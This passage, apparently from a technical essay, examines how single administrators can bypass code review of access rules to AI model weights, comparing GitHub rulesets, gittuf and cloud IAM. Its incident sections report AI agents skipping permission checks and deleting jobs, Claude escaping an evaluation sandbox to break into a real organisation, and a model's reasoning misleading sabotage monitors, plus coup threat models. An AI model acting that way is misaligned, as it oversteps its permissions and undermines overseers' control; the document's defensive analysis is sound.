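| Ruleset, which makes the approvals compulsory, and its bypass list | Repository administrators and organisation owners | None | GitHub's audit log |
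| Organisation settings, including who is an administrator | Organisation owners | None | GitHub's audit log |
| Login system, which establishes who can sign in to which account | Login administrators | Depends on the product and its settings | The login system's own log |

The example company chose the approvers in the first three rows. The entries marked "None" reflect how GitHub works unless a company adds controls of its own.

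Getting a bad change through any of the first three layers requires two people to cooperate or one to deceive the other, but one person is enough for each of the next three. Because someone who controls a lower layer can undo the protection of those above it, one person can get a bad change through the whole chain, even if the access file requires five approvers.

An administrator who deletes a requirement still leaves an entry in the audit log, so colleagues can find out afterwards. GitHub keeps most entries for 180 days, but a company can copy them to storage that another team controls. Changes to a ruleset should be rare, so that team can ask about every one. This works only if the forge's log is accurate, and Yelgundhalli and colleagues point out that users cannot verify it. A company that runs its own forge also has to trust the administrators of those servers.

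### Ownership files, rulesets and bypass lists

GitHub's ownership file has the name `CODEOWNERS`. Each line gives a path and the people or teams who own it:

```
/access/     @lab/weights-owners
/checks/     @lab/security
/.github/    @lab/security
```

When a pull request touches a file in `/access/`, GitHub requests a review from the owners of the weights. If a path has several owners, approval from any one of them is enough. GitHub reads the ownership file from the target branch, not the proposed version, so authors cannot appoint themselves as reviewers in the same pull request. An automated check of the file is worthwhile because GitHub ignores any line with invalid syntax, which leaves that path without its intended owner.

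The third line covers the folder that contains the ownership file, so the current owners must agree before anyone can replace them. GitHub's documentation recommends this because otherwise any reviewer could approve a change of owners.

An ownership file only requests reviews. To make them compulsory, an administrator has to protect the branch that the company deploys from. GitHub offers two ways to do this, branch protection rules and the newer rulesets. If several rulesets cover one branch, the strictest version of each rule applies. An organisation owner can also impose a ruleset on many repositories, and the administrators of a single repository cannot loosen it. That reduces the number of people who can weaken review, perhaps from thirty to three, but any one of them can still do so alone.

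GitHub has two optional settings for changes made after approval. One cancels earlier approvals when somebody adds commits, and the other requires approval of the final version from someone other than the person who pushed the last change. Without them, an approval of the `evals` line could count towards a later version that the approver never read.

A ruleset can also have a bypass list of roles, teams or programs that are exempt from it. Exemptions have ordinary uses, such as letting a program update version numbers every night or an on-call team repair an outage. A company can restrict an exemption to pull requests, so that the exempt person can skip the approval but still leaves a visible proposal. Under the older branch protection rules, administrators are exempt unless somebody turns on a setting that includes them.

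Anyone who can read a repository on GitHub can see its active rulesets, but GitHub's API returns the bypass list only to people who can edit the ruleset. An engineer can therefore learn that changes to the access file need an owner's approval without learning who may skip that approval. A company that wants staff to trust its review rules could publish the bypass list internally, with a reason and an end date for each entry.

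Even if a bypass list is empty, an administrator can add an exemption later. In 2025, Yelgundhalli and colleagues found that forges had no way to require several people to approve changes to their own security controls. They also criticised forges for giving repository owners their full powers whenever they sign in, even for ordinary coding, so a thief who steals the session gets those powers too. A company can reduce this risk by giving administrators a separate account for administrative work.

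In 2018, an attacker gained access to one administrator's account at the Gentoo project, which develops a version of Linux. The attacker used it to remove every developer's access to the project's GitHub organisation and push malicious changes to its repositories. Gentoo's developers believe the attacker had obtained the administrator's password.

### Where a developer can stop the chain

One option is to give the review rules their own repository and team. GitLab supports this with "security policy projects". A security team writes approval rules as files in a separate project, and an owner links that project to one repository or a group of them. Engineers who edit access files then don't need write access to the rules that govern their review. This slows legitimate changes to the rules, because each one has to go through a central team that may know little about the work. The link between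 the projects is also a setting, so the people who control that setting can remove it.

Anthropic's log of policy updates (2026) includes a non-binding list of related safeguards that the company planned in October 2024. Under the plan, engineers would have to define all new production infrastructure as code, and the security team would review changes to it. The list also paired mandatory code review with approval by several people, to end persistent, high-privilege access to model weights. The company had put parts of this plan into effect by May 2025 but has not disclosed who can change the settings that make these reviews compulsory.

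A central team also has to keep its rules consistent across many repositories. According to *SourceFabric* (Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues, 2026), the administrators who configure a repository group are usually not the people who define the company's security requirements. These administrators may misread a requirement or overlook a group when the requirement changes. SourceFabric lets the security team sign a policy once, and each subscribing repository then picks up new versions automatically. The researchers measured an overhead of about 42 kilobytes and a few milliseconds per verification. However, a mistake in any shared policy reaches every repository that uses it.

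A company can also require two approvers from different reporting lines, such as security and infrastructure, for any change to the review rules. This resembles NIST's optional control on dual authorisation, but adds the condition that no single manager can pressure both people. GitHub has no record of who reports to whom, so the company has to keep the two teams separate and check their membership whenever someone changes jobs. An approver from another department may also understand less about what a setting does. GitHub does not enforce the two-approver rule for changes to its own settings, so the company needs another way to enforce it. It could require two people to unlock the only account with owner's rights, though this would slow the response when something breaks at night.

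A developer can also manage the settings as code. Terraform can create GitHub rulesets as well as cloud permissions, so a new entry on a bypass list would appear in a pull request like any other edit. Comparing the files with the live settings daily would reveal most changes made by hand. The problem remains, however, because Terraform needs a credential with administrator rights over the settings, and anyone who controls it can change the review rules. Organisation owners can also still edit the settings directly, and the repository that holds the new files needs its own review rules.

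An outside standard can at least define what adequate review means. SLSA, the framework that Anthropic uses to verify signatures in its build system, now has a "source track" with four levels for source code:

- Level 1 requires version control.
- Level 2 requires a preserved history and evidence of how each version came about.
- Level 3 requires technical controls that the organisation enforces continuously.
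- Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch.

The system that hosts the code issues signed statements about each version, and a deployment pipeline can reject any version that lacks the required ones. At Level 4, one person could not put the `evals` line into effect alone. But the pipeline would still depend on the host that signed the statement and the administrators who configured it. Anthropic's account of SLSA covers build integrity, so it does not establish which source level, if any, the company meets.

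### How gittuf removes the single administrator

gittuf, the system that Yelgundhalli and colleagues built, requires several signatures for a change to the rules and lets anyone with a copy of the repository check them. A policy for the running example, adapted from the paper's notation, might read:

```
rootOfTrust:
  rootOfTrust: (2, {R1, R2, R3})
  primary:     (2, {P1, P2, P3})

ruleFile: primary
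  protect-main:   {git:refs/heads/main} -> (2, {Carla, Dmitri, Elena})
  protect-checks: {file:checks/*}       -> (2, {Elena, Farid, Grace})
```

Senior staff hold six cryptographic keys, R1 to R3 and P1 to P3. The root of trust lists the R keys and the number of them that must sign any new version of it, which is two. Those signatures must come from R keys listed in the previous version. A change to the primary rule file needs signatures from two of the three P keys. That file requires two of three named people to approve any change to `main`, the branch that the company deploys from, and two of a different three to approve any change to the check files.

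The root's owners can also delegate control of individual folders. If Elena alone were responsible for one folder, she could authorise more people to edit it, but she could not override the rules above hers or give herself power over another folder. This helps a large company because a team can manage its own reviewers without gaining power over other teams' reviewers.

gittuf also keeps a log inside the repository. Each time somebody pushes a change, their software adds a signed entry, and each entry depends mathematically on the one before, so nobody can delete or reorder entries without leaving a mismatch. Every developer's copy of the repository includes the log.

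To approve the `evals` line, Carla signs a statement that names the branch, its current state and the exact contents of the files after the change. Dmitri then merges the change and signs the log entry. If the author alters even one character after Carla signs, the contents no longer match her statement and her approval does not count. GitHub's optional setting for renewed approval has a similar purpose, but here the signature provides the protection. Including the branch's current state prevents anyone from reusing an old approval to roll the files back.

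Anyone with a copy of the repository can check each entry in gittuf's signed log against the policy that applied at the time, and each new policy against the one before it. If a GitHub administrator deleted the ruleset and merged a change without approval, GitHub would accept it, but every gittuf check would fail because a signature would be missing. According to *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026), an intruder who controls the forge itself can create a commit that looks valid, but cannot sign a valid log entry, because the forge does not hold the developers' keys.

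The deployment pipeline is the most important place to check signatures for access rules. If the pipeline checks them before `terraform apply`, a grant without them never takes effect. Whoever configures the pipeline could remove the check, so its configuration needs equal protection.

Assume again that compromises are independent and that each administrator has the 2% annual chance of compromise from the earlier invented example. An attacker who needs any one of three administrators then has about a 5.9% chance of succeeding in a year, and an attacker who needs two of the three keys has about a 0.12% chance. A company also has to consider lost keys. If a policy change requires two of three keys, the company can lose one and still make changes, but if it requires all three, one lost key blocks every change. Requiring two of five keys allows for three losses, but ten pairs of people could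 then collude instead of three.

### What gittuf costs and what it leaves open

The researchers measured gittuf on the public histories of two large projects, Git and Kubernetes. For Kubernetes, they wrote one rule for the main branch and 30 for folders, which together covered nearly 12,000 files and more than 2,400 contributors' keys. They ran the checks on a machine with a laptop-class processor.

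| Repository and rules | Average time to verify one push | Time to verify 1,000 pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Git, branch and tag rules | 0.0015 to 0.07 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| Kubernetes, branch rule only | 0.02 to 0.10 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Kubernetes, branch and folder rules | 0.29 to 0.59 seconds | 413 seconds |

The extra data increased the size of the repositories by 0.7% to 3.6%. A repository of access files is much smaller than the Kubernetes repository and changes much less often. If engineers merged 20 changes a week, checking a year's history at the slowest measured rate would take about ten minutes, and checking one new change would take under a second.

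These figures exclude the time people spend issuing keys, replacing lost ones and finding a second signatory when a rule must change quickly. The paper acknowledges that waiting for every privileged user to agree could delay work, which is why gittuf lets a company choose how many signatures to require. The paper does not measure how long people wait.

Yelgundhalli and colleagues also examined seven real attacks on source code, including the one on Gentoo, and concluded that gittuf can protect against all of them. They worked from public accounts and did not re-enact the attacks. They chose attacks in which somebody changed code without authority, the problem gittuf addresses, and left out thefts of code. The result shows that the design addresses known attacks, but not how well people would operate it.

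If two holders of R keys collude, gittuf still treats their new policy as valid, although everyone with a copy of the repository can see it. The first set of keys must be introduced in a trustworthy way, because there is no earlier policy to check it against. The researchers also exclude attacks in which a forge keeps serving an old version of the repository, since developers talk to each other and would soon notice. That reasoning is weaker for an automated pipeline, which lacks this informal check and might keep applying an old file that lists a group whose access the company has ended.

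gittuf is past the prototype stage but not yet a standard tool. Bloomberg, the financial data company, has been testing it, and the Open Source Security Foundation has promoted it from its entry level to the next one, according to OpenSSF's *From Sandbox to Incubating*. No AI developer is publicly known to use it. Other safeguards against hasty or secret rule changes include a waiting period before a change takes effect, outside witnesses who receive a copy of it, and the larger majorities that constitutions require for amendments.

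### The argument for restricting leaders

Every reporting line ends with the chief executive, who can appoint both approvers, replace one who refuses, or order an administrator to change a setting. How far review rules should bind the people at the top is therefore a separate dispute, and the answer depends on how much harm they could do.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that the harm could be extreme. Anyone who has tried to seize power illegally has needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, who could refuse. Sufficiently advanced AI could remove that check by doing their work instead. The paper describes three dangers. Leaders could deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Somebody could train hidden loyalties into a model that other institutions later adopt. A few people could also keep the most capable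 systems to themselves and use them for strategy, hacking or weapons development.

A person who controls access grants can decide who may alter a training run and who may use an unreleased model without the usual limits. If one administrator can rewrite the review rules, a leader needs only that administrator's help to get around them, or no help if the leader has the same rights. The paper therefore recommends that developers restrict and monitor what their own senior staff can do with powerful systems.

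The argument depends on a forecast that AI will be able to replace most of the people a coup would need. Someone who doubts the forecast can still accept a weaker version of the argument, because an attacker who steals someone's credentials gains that person's powers, and senior people are attractive targets. An objection in principle is that a chief executive is legally responsible for the company, and a rule that lets two engineers overrule her gives power to people whom neither the board nor the public chose.

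Two-party approval forces a chief executive who wants to change the rules to ask someone else, who can refuse or report the request. She could still order the change openly and dismiss everyone who objects, but an administrator's account would let her make it in secret. A person who refuses needs somewhere to report the request. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, promised protection from retaliation and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the policy. Reports about the officer who runs the process could go to the board. In March 2026, Anthropic announced that it had expanded these channels.

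### Anthropic's definition of an insider

The same framework shows how a single definition can change which insiders a standard covers. Anthropic's stricter security standard, ASL-3, excludes "sophisticated" insiders such as Ana, who can request temporary access. The only insiders it covers are "basic" ones, who have neither persistent nor temporary access to systems that process model weights. Until May 14, 2025, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On that day, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working under a state's influence. Eight days later, it announced that the ASL-3 protections were in force.

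Anthropic called the amendment "a minor revision" and explained it in the policy's changelog. At this level of capability, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons. It thought they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft, so the few employees able to steal a model added little risk. The other danger it considered was an AI system sabotaging the company from within, which generally does not depend on stolen weights.

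Critics doubted that the change was minor. If many technical staff have the relevant access, the exclusion also weakens the promise to stop criminal hackers, because hackers commonly break into an employee's account and use its rights. A commenter repeated this point in late 2025 under Habryka's post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*. Habryka's own argument was about cloud providers. Anthropic had promised to resist corporate espionage teams, and he argued that such teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could probably extract weights from their own data centres if an executive told them to.

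An Anthropic employee replied that the May amendment had excluded this scenario, since people at those companies with authorised access would count as insiders. Habryka objected that most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the broad reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had expected 50 to 100. The employee answered that thousands of people at partner companies did not have authorised access to the weights, and that most people with such access would be inside Anthropic.

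The exchange also showed that the policy's wording did not match its intended meaning. The employee had understood sophisticated insiders to be people with authorised access to the weights themselves, but the policy refers to "access to systems that process model weights". He could not explain the wording, even after asking colleagues. The two phrases cover different people, because someone may be able to log in to a machine that runs a model without permission to read the model's files.

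The amendment also shows a limit of shared control over rules. Under the policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that advises on the company's mission. A procedure like this stops one person from weakening a standard alone, but the whole group can still agree to weaken it. Outsiders learned the reasons for the amendment only because the policy also requires a public changelog.

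Anthropic has since recommended that the industry as a whole treat insiders much more strictly. The recommendation appeared in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) in February and remains in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. Under it, once AI can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, a developer should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. This will probably require internal controls or monitoring that restrict everyone "up to and including the company's CEO", along with the most privileged technical staff.

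GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic will try to promote its industry recommendations, including this standard, but does not commit to them unilaterally or unconditionally. Anthropic's own plan for the same threshold includes keeping central logs of all critical AI development and using AI systems to search them for worrying behaviour by people and other AI systems. This would help detect an administrator who weakened a review rule, but would not by itself require a second person to approve the change first.

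In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the inclusion of the chief executive. He objected that each company would presumably judge whether its own argument was strong enough, and he would not trust every developer to do that. The objection is especially strong for insiders, because the leaders whom the controls should restrict would also decide whether the controls are sufficient.

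### An engineer who can merge access rules

Anthropic has not publicly explained how its definitions apply to someone who can change access rules but cannot read the weights. Suppose Farid maintains the developer's access repository but has no grant on `weights-prod`, cannot log in to any machine that processes weights, and is not allowed to request temporary access.

Farid appears to be a basic insider under both the literal definition and the intended meaning that the employee described, though this is an inference from the wording. Anthropic promised "robust controls" against basic insiders, so stopping Farid from granting himself access would fall within the standard.

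The actual power of someone classed as a basic insider depends on the review rules. If a merge needs approval from an owner they cannot replace, their access stays at the basic level. If they can edit the ruleset or add themselves to the bypass list, they can obtain the access of a sophisticated insider without asking anyone. An organisation owner or a login administrator could be in the same position despite having no apparent connection to the weights.

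A developer could remove the ambiguity by counting anyone who can single-handedly change access to the weights as already having access. That count would probably be larger than the number of people with grants, and it would fall each time the company required a second person for another row of the table.

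## What changes access without passing review

Farid, who maintains the access repository, can give himself access to `weights-prod` only by getting a change merged. Other people can change who has read access to the bucket without touching the repository, so their changes bypass reviewers and check files. They can do this in six main ways.

| Route | Example for `weights-prod` | Where it leaves a trace |
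|---|---|---|
| Console or API | An administrator gives Ben the reading role by hand | Google Cloud's audit log |
| Group membership | A group manager adds Ben to `evals` | The login directory's log |
| Data and flags that rules read | A clerk marks Ben as vetted in a personnel record | The personnel system's log, if it keeps one |
| Emergency access | An engineer on night duty uses a break-glass account | The audit log and an alert |
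| Vendors' systems | A contractor finds a key that opens the developer's systems | The vendor's logs, which the developer may not see |
| Higher administrative layers | An administrator gives Ben a reading role across the whole organisation | The organisation's audit log |

A company sets up break-glass access on purpose and can attach alarms to it. Most of the other routes come with the cloud service, the login directory or a vendor's contract, and a company may have them without choosing them.

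AI developers have disclosed several failures of this kind. The cases below concerned prompts, safety filters, API keys, agents and network settings, and none involved an unreviewed grant of access to model weights. They show how a control can lapse unnoticed, so they are useful as examples but weak evidence of how often access rules lapse.

### Grants made in the console

Google Cloud gives seven steps for granting a role on a bucket through its web console, and none of them involves a second person. An administrator could follow them to give Ben the reading role on `weights-prod`. Whether Terraform detects the change depends on which of three block types the engineers used in the access file.

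The running example uses `google_storage_bucket_iam_member`. With this block type, Terraform checks only the grants it manages, here those for `training` and `evals`, so it leaves Ben's grant in place. If the administrator had deleted the `evals` grant by hand instead, the plan would have restored it. The block type therefore restores missing grants but doesn't remove extra ones, even though removing extra grants matters more for protecting weights.

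The engineers could have declared the complete list of readers instead:

```hcl
resource "google_storage_bucket_iam_binding" "weights_readers" {
  bucket  = "weights-prod"
  role    = "roles/storage.objectViewer"
  members = [
    "group:training@example.com",
    "group:evals@example.com",
  ]
}
```

Terraform would then compare this list with everyone who holds the role on the bucket, and the next plan would contain Ben's removal:

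```
~ members = [
    - "user:ben@example.com",
      # (2 unchanged elements hidden)
  ]

Plan: 0 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

The third type, `google_storage_bucket_iam_policy`, sets every grant on the bucket at once. Pulumi's definitions of the three types lead to these results at the next apply, if the access file declares only the reading role:

| How Ben gained access | Block adds one holder | Block sets all holders of the reading role | Block sets the whole policy |
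|---|---|---|---|
| Reading role on the bucket | Stays | Terraform removes it | Terraform removes it |
| Administrator role on the bucket | Stays | Stays | Terraform removes it |
| Reading role on the whole project | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Membership of `evals` | Stays | Stays | Stays |

So even the strictest type clears only the bucket's own list. It can also disrupt Google's services, which sometimes receive roles automatically, because overwriting the whole list removes those roles too. Google Cloud therefore recommends the type that adds one holder, but a developer that follows this advice everywhere will leave Ben's grant in place.

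A bucket of weights is a reasonable exception, because it should have few holders and the team can list them all. But a mistake can cut off people who need access. The sample code in OpenFabr's *IAM policy for Cloud Storage Bucket*, a copy of the documentation for Terraform's Google plug-in, sets a policy whose only entry makes one user an administrator of the bucket. An engineer who applied that code to `weights-prod` would remove everyone else from the bucket's policy, including the training group. The team also has to avoid mixing block types on one bucket, because if one file sets the whole policy and another adds holders, each deployment may undo the other's work.

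Separate tools can compare declared permissions with live ones and report Ben's grant whichever block type the team uses.

### Prompt changes at xAI

In February 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok briefly refused to use sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The cause was a new line in Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added the line "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI let users read the prompt and reverted the change after they pointed it out. Babuschkin took this as a sign that the system was working.

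It happened again three months later, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. Somebody changed the prompt of the Grok account that answers posts on X, and Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said in a statement, which VentureBeat reprinted, that the change had bypassed its code review process for prompts. It promised to add more checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, set up a 24-hour monitoring team, and publish Grok's prompts on GitHub.

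Both incidents involved prompts rather than access rules, and neither gave anyone access to data. But the same kind of control applies to both, since a colleague should approve the text before it takes effect in a live system. Babuschkin did not say whether xAI's rules required approval in February. By May the company had a review process, but at least one person could get around it.

xAI has not explained how. The person may have edited the live prompt directly, had an exemption from review, or used an administrator's account, and each of these would need a different fix. Publishing the prompts helps only if the published text matches the live one. Somebody who edits the live system directly leaves the repository unchanged, so outsiders would notice only from the chatbot's behaviour.

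### Group membership and the data behind a rule

The access file gives the `evals` group the reading role, but the login directory determines who belongs to it. Depending on the settings, a group's manager can add members, or a personnel system fills the group from job titles. A clerk who changes Ben's title to "evaluator" might then give him access to the production weights without knowing that the group has it.

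The developer can declare the twelve members in an access file, as OpenAI's guide for its customers does with its sample group. Each new colleague then needs a pull request, but a directory administrator can still add someone by hand. A cleaner solution is a group used only for `weights-prod` that only the pipeline can edit and that cannot contain other groups. Such a group would also have kept out the 40 contractors in `vendor-redteam`.

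Access rules also depend on other data. The Cedar policy that admits only vetted staff relies on the record behind `vetted`, so anyone who can edit that record can satisfy the rule. Reviewing the rule does not protect against bad data, a problem Google Cloud had in a different system on June 12, 2025.

Google had added new code to Service Control, a system that checks requests to its cloud services. It released the code one region at a time, but the faulty part ran only on a certain kind of policy data, which did not exist during the release. According to Google's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025), a policy change at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time contained blank fields and spread worldwide within seconds. The new code could not handle the blanks, and Service Control crashed in region after region.

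The gradual release limited the spread of code but not of data. Google added that it could have caught the fault before customers were affected if it had used a feature flag, a switch that turns new code on for a few projects at a time (reposted in Ventrata, 2025).

The policy data concerned quotas, which limit how much of a service a customer may use, and nobody gained improper access. In its first analysis, reposted in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, Google attributed the outage to an invalid automated update that caused its systems to reject outside requests. Engineers restored most regions within two hours by bypassing the quota check. If an access system failed in the same way, bypassing its check would let everyone in. A developer therefore has to decide in advance what should happen when the data behind an access rule is missing, and prepare a repair that leaves the rule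 on.

### Flags that switch off a safeguard

Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where outside workers test and rate its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's August risk report, the traffic carried a flag meant only for internal use. The flag turned off both blocking and logging of anything the classifiers would have caught. About 50,000 people, vetted by vendors rather than by Anthropic, produced roughly 133 million exchanges in that time.

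Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the stored conversations, and the model marked 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from attempts to find the models' weaknesses. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The flag changed what people could get a model to do, not which models or files they could reach. An access rule could fail the same way if the program that enforces it skipped the check for any request labelled "internal". The rule in the repository would still look correct, and so would every pull request that had changed it.

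The gap probably lasted so long because the flag also silenced the alarm. The platforms handled about 400,000 exchanges a day on average, so an alert for when no classifier results arrived at all could have exposed the problem within days. Developers that depend on logs should monitor whether the logs are still arriving.

Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report while the gap was open. It has since written that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and that other similar problems are more likely to exist than it had thought. Several of Anthropic's statements about code review and two-party approval also come from that report. Those statements may well be accurate, but a company can describe its controls honestly and still leave out a whole system it had not considered.

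*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident inside the company that also involved a leftover setting. An employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, an open-ended job on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions made the agent start further agents with an option that skips permission checks. One of these deleted a large number of other jobs, which is how staff found out. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but the company has no monitoring record to confirm this.

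As far as the public accounts show, nobody had changed a grant. The agents apparently used existing permissions without the check that would normally have limited their use. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the option. Its monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of such clusters, according to a passage that thezvi quotes from the August report.

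### Keys and networks at outside companies

A developer's review rules do not cover a vendor's own accounts, networks and settings. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a secret string that identifies a program to a service. They used the key to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which was accessible to them for about two weeks.

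Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and reported that nobody had obtained weights or customer data. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) describes what may be the same incident. It reports that members of a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced its limited release.

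This was a failure of access control, although it involved the use of models and not their weights. Anyone who copies a key gains its permissions, and a reviewer who approved a grant to the data collection platform would not have known that contractors could extract its key. Giving each project its own key, limited to the models that project needs, would have exposed less.

The failure Anthropic disclosed in July involved network settings. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude had to break into the computers of fictional companies. An outside firm, Irregular, ran the test environments. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither company knew about had left the connection open. In three incidents, Claude reached the internet and broke into the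 systems of a real organisation, mostly through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords.

Nobody had changed an access rule at Anthropic, and the test machines had no connection to its sensitive internal systems. Both companies had relied on a description of the network without adequately testing whether it was true. Anthropic began searching its records only after OpenAI disclosed its models' escape on July 21. Those models had exploited an unknown software flaw, so that case does not show a wrongly set permission or network rule. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found incidents going back to April, and it later found a fourth, from January.

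US Congressman Greg Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unexpected outgoing traffic before July 23. He wrote in a follow-up letter that the company's reply had not addressed the question.

In August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify that the test environment is isolated before each evaluation. Testers should also have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close supervision and without an internet connection. The environment should connect only to the model's API, and the API keys should stay outside it. A developer whose partners hold copies of its weights could demand similar proof about permissions, such as by running the dummy-file test on the partner's servers.

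### Administrators above the repository

Cloud accounts form a hierarchy, and a rule that binds everyone lower down may not bind the people at the top. AWS lets a company join its accounts into an organisation and apply "service control policies" to them. Such a policy grants nothing. It limits what people and programs in those accounts can do, whatever other permissions they have. If the developer kept `weights-prod` at AWS, this policy would stop anyone except the pipeline from changing the bucket's own access policy:

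```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": ["s3:PutBucketPolicy", "s3:DeleteBucketPolicy"],
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::weights-prod",
    "Condition": {"ArnNotLike": {
      "aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/access-pipeline"
    }}
  }]
}
```

A complete version would also cover other ways to give access, such as attaching a permission to a user.

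According to AWS, service control policies do not restrict users or roles in the management account, the account from which a company runs its organisation. An administrator of that account could change the bucket's policy despite the rule if the weights were stored there, or remove the rule first if they were in another account. A reviewer who reads the policy in a pull request cannot see which account holds the bucket and so cannot tell whether the policy protects it. AWS advises customers to keep their ordinary resources out of the management account, partly because of this exemption.

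On Google Cloud, an organisation administrator has comparable power and can usually grant herself a role that every project and bucket inherits. None of the three bucket-level Terraform blocks would remove that grant. The developer can also manage the organisation's grants in access files, but somebody still needs the rights to set up the organisation and repair it when the pipeline fails.

### Taking write permission away from people

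The most direct remedy is to let only the pipeline identity change permissions. The developer first has to find everyone who can change them now. For `weights-prod`, that includes anyone with an administrative role on the bucket, its project or the organisation. It also includes anyone who can add permissions to a role they already hold, and anyone who can run a program as the pipeline identity.

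Google's older, very broad "basic roles" are likely to grant unexpected access. Google Cloud warns that they include thousands of permissions across all its services and advises against granting them in production unless there is no alternative. Administrators can use Google's simulator to test whether a narrower role would interrupt someone's work.

Removing people's permissions causes problems besides slower changes. If the pipeline breaks, nobody can change access except through a break-glass account, and staff who use such accounts often will stop treating them as exceptional. Old programs may also depend on permissions that nobody remembers granting, and they fail when those permissions are removed.

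Anthropic's security effort in spring 2026 gives a rough idea of how much work a large clean-up can take. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer. Besides reducing standing access, the company blocked outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default and retired old configurations, so the permission changes alone took less work than the whole effort.

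### The pipeline identity as a target

When people lose these permissions, the pipeline identity becomes the most powerful account in the system, so the developer has to protect both its credentials and the events that start the pipeline.

A credential stored as a file works until somebody cancels it, and a thief needs to copy it only once. The developer can avoid storing one at all. When a job starts, GitHub can give it a signed statement of the repository and branch it is running from, and Google Cloud can exchange this statement for a credential that soon expires. A condition limits which jobs may make the exchange:

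```
assertion.repository == "lab/access" &&
assertion.ref == "refs/heads/main"
```

Without the second line, an engineer could add a job to an unreviewed branch, run it with the pipeline identity and grant herself access before anyone had looked at her change.

The plan step needs its own identity. A build server runs `terraform plan` on pull requests that nobody has approved yet, and a Terraform configuration can make the server run other programs while it computes the plan. The author of a pull request could therefore run their own code with the plan step's permissions. If the plan step's identity can read settings but not change them, the author cannot use it to grant access. That identity should not be able to read the model weights either.

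The developer can also split the pipeline's permissions between two identities. One could manage only the weights, from a small repository with its own owners, while the other manages everything else. An attacker who corrupts a plug-in in the ordinary pipeline then cannot open `weights-prod`. The developer would have to maintain a second pipeline, and any change that involves both would need two reviews.

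None of this restricts the build server's administrators. They can alter a job's commands or copy its credential while it runs, so any one of them, acting alone, can in effect change access to the weights.

A hijacked pipeline leaves the same kind of log entry as an uncompromised one, so the security team has to match every permission change in Google Cloud's log with a merged pull request and the plan that Terraform computed from it.

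### Searching central records

That comparison already needs records from three systems, and tracing the other routes also requires logs from the login directory and from vendors. Anthropic plans to gather far more records than these. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* set January 1, 2027 as the target for moving toward an "eyes on everything" plan, under which AI would search central records of all critical AI development. The goal was still open in the October 2026 version. The roadmap does not list access changes among those records, but they would be an obvious thing to include.

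A system like this could connect events that look harmless separately. Suppose a group manager adds Ben to `evals` at 2:00, Ben reads `weights-prod` for the first time at 2:10, and a large upload leaves the cluster at 2:15. The directory, storage service and network each log one of these events, if the developer has turned on read logging. An analyst or program with all three logs could detect the pattern within minutes.

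Anthropic's present monitoring is less complete. According to the August risk report, one of its monitors checked only 0.2% of a broad category of internal traffic in which models use tools. If each action has the same independent chance of being selected, the monitor has an 18% chance of checking at least one of 100 suspicious actions, and a 0.2% chance of checking a suspicious action if there is only one. Anthropic wrote on August 31 that it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents. A developer should check every permission change, since a thief may need only one grant. This is feasible because permission changes are much rarer than model outputs.

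An AI system can miss information even when the records are complete. Anthropic (2026) explains in a later assessment that its first search for the July incidents overlooked a set of transcripts containing the fourth one. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million selected by the scan, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The assessment also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation. An insider could try the same with a plausible description in a pull request or reason in an access request. A program that searches access records should therefore establish who gained which permission and how before considering the reason they gave.

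## Whether AI systems may write and approve access changes

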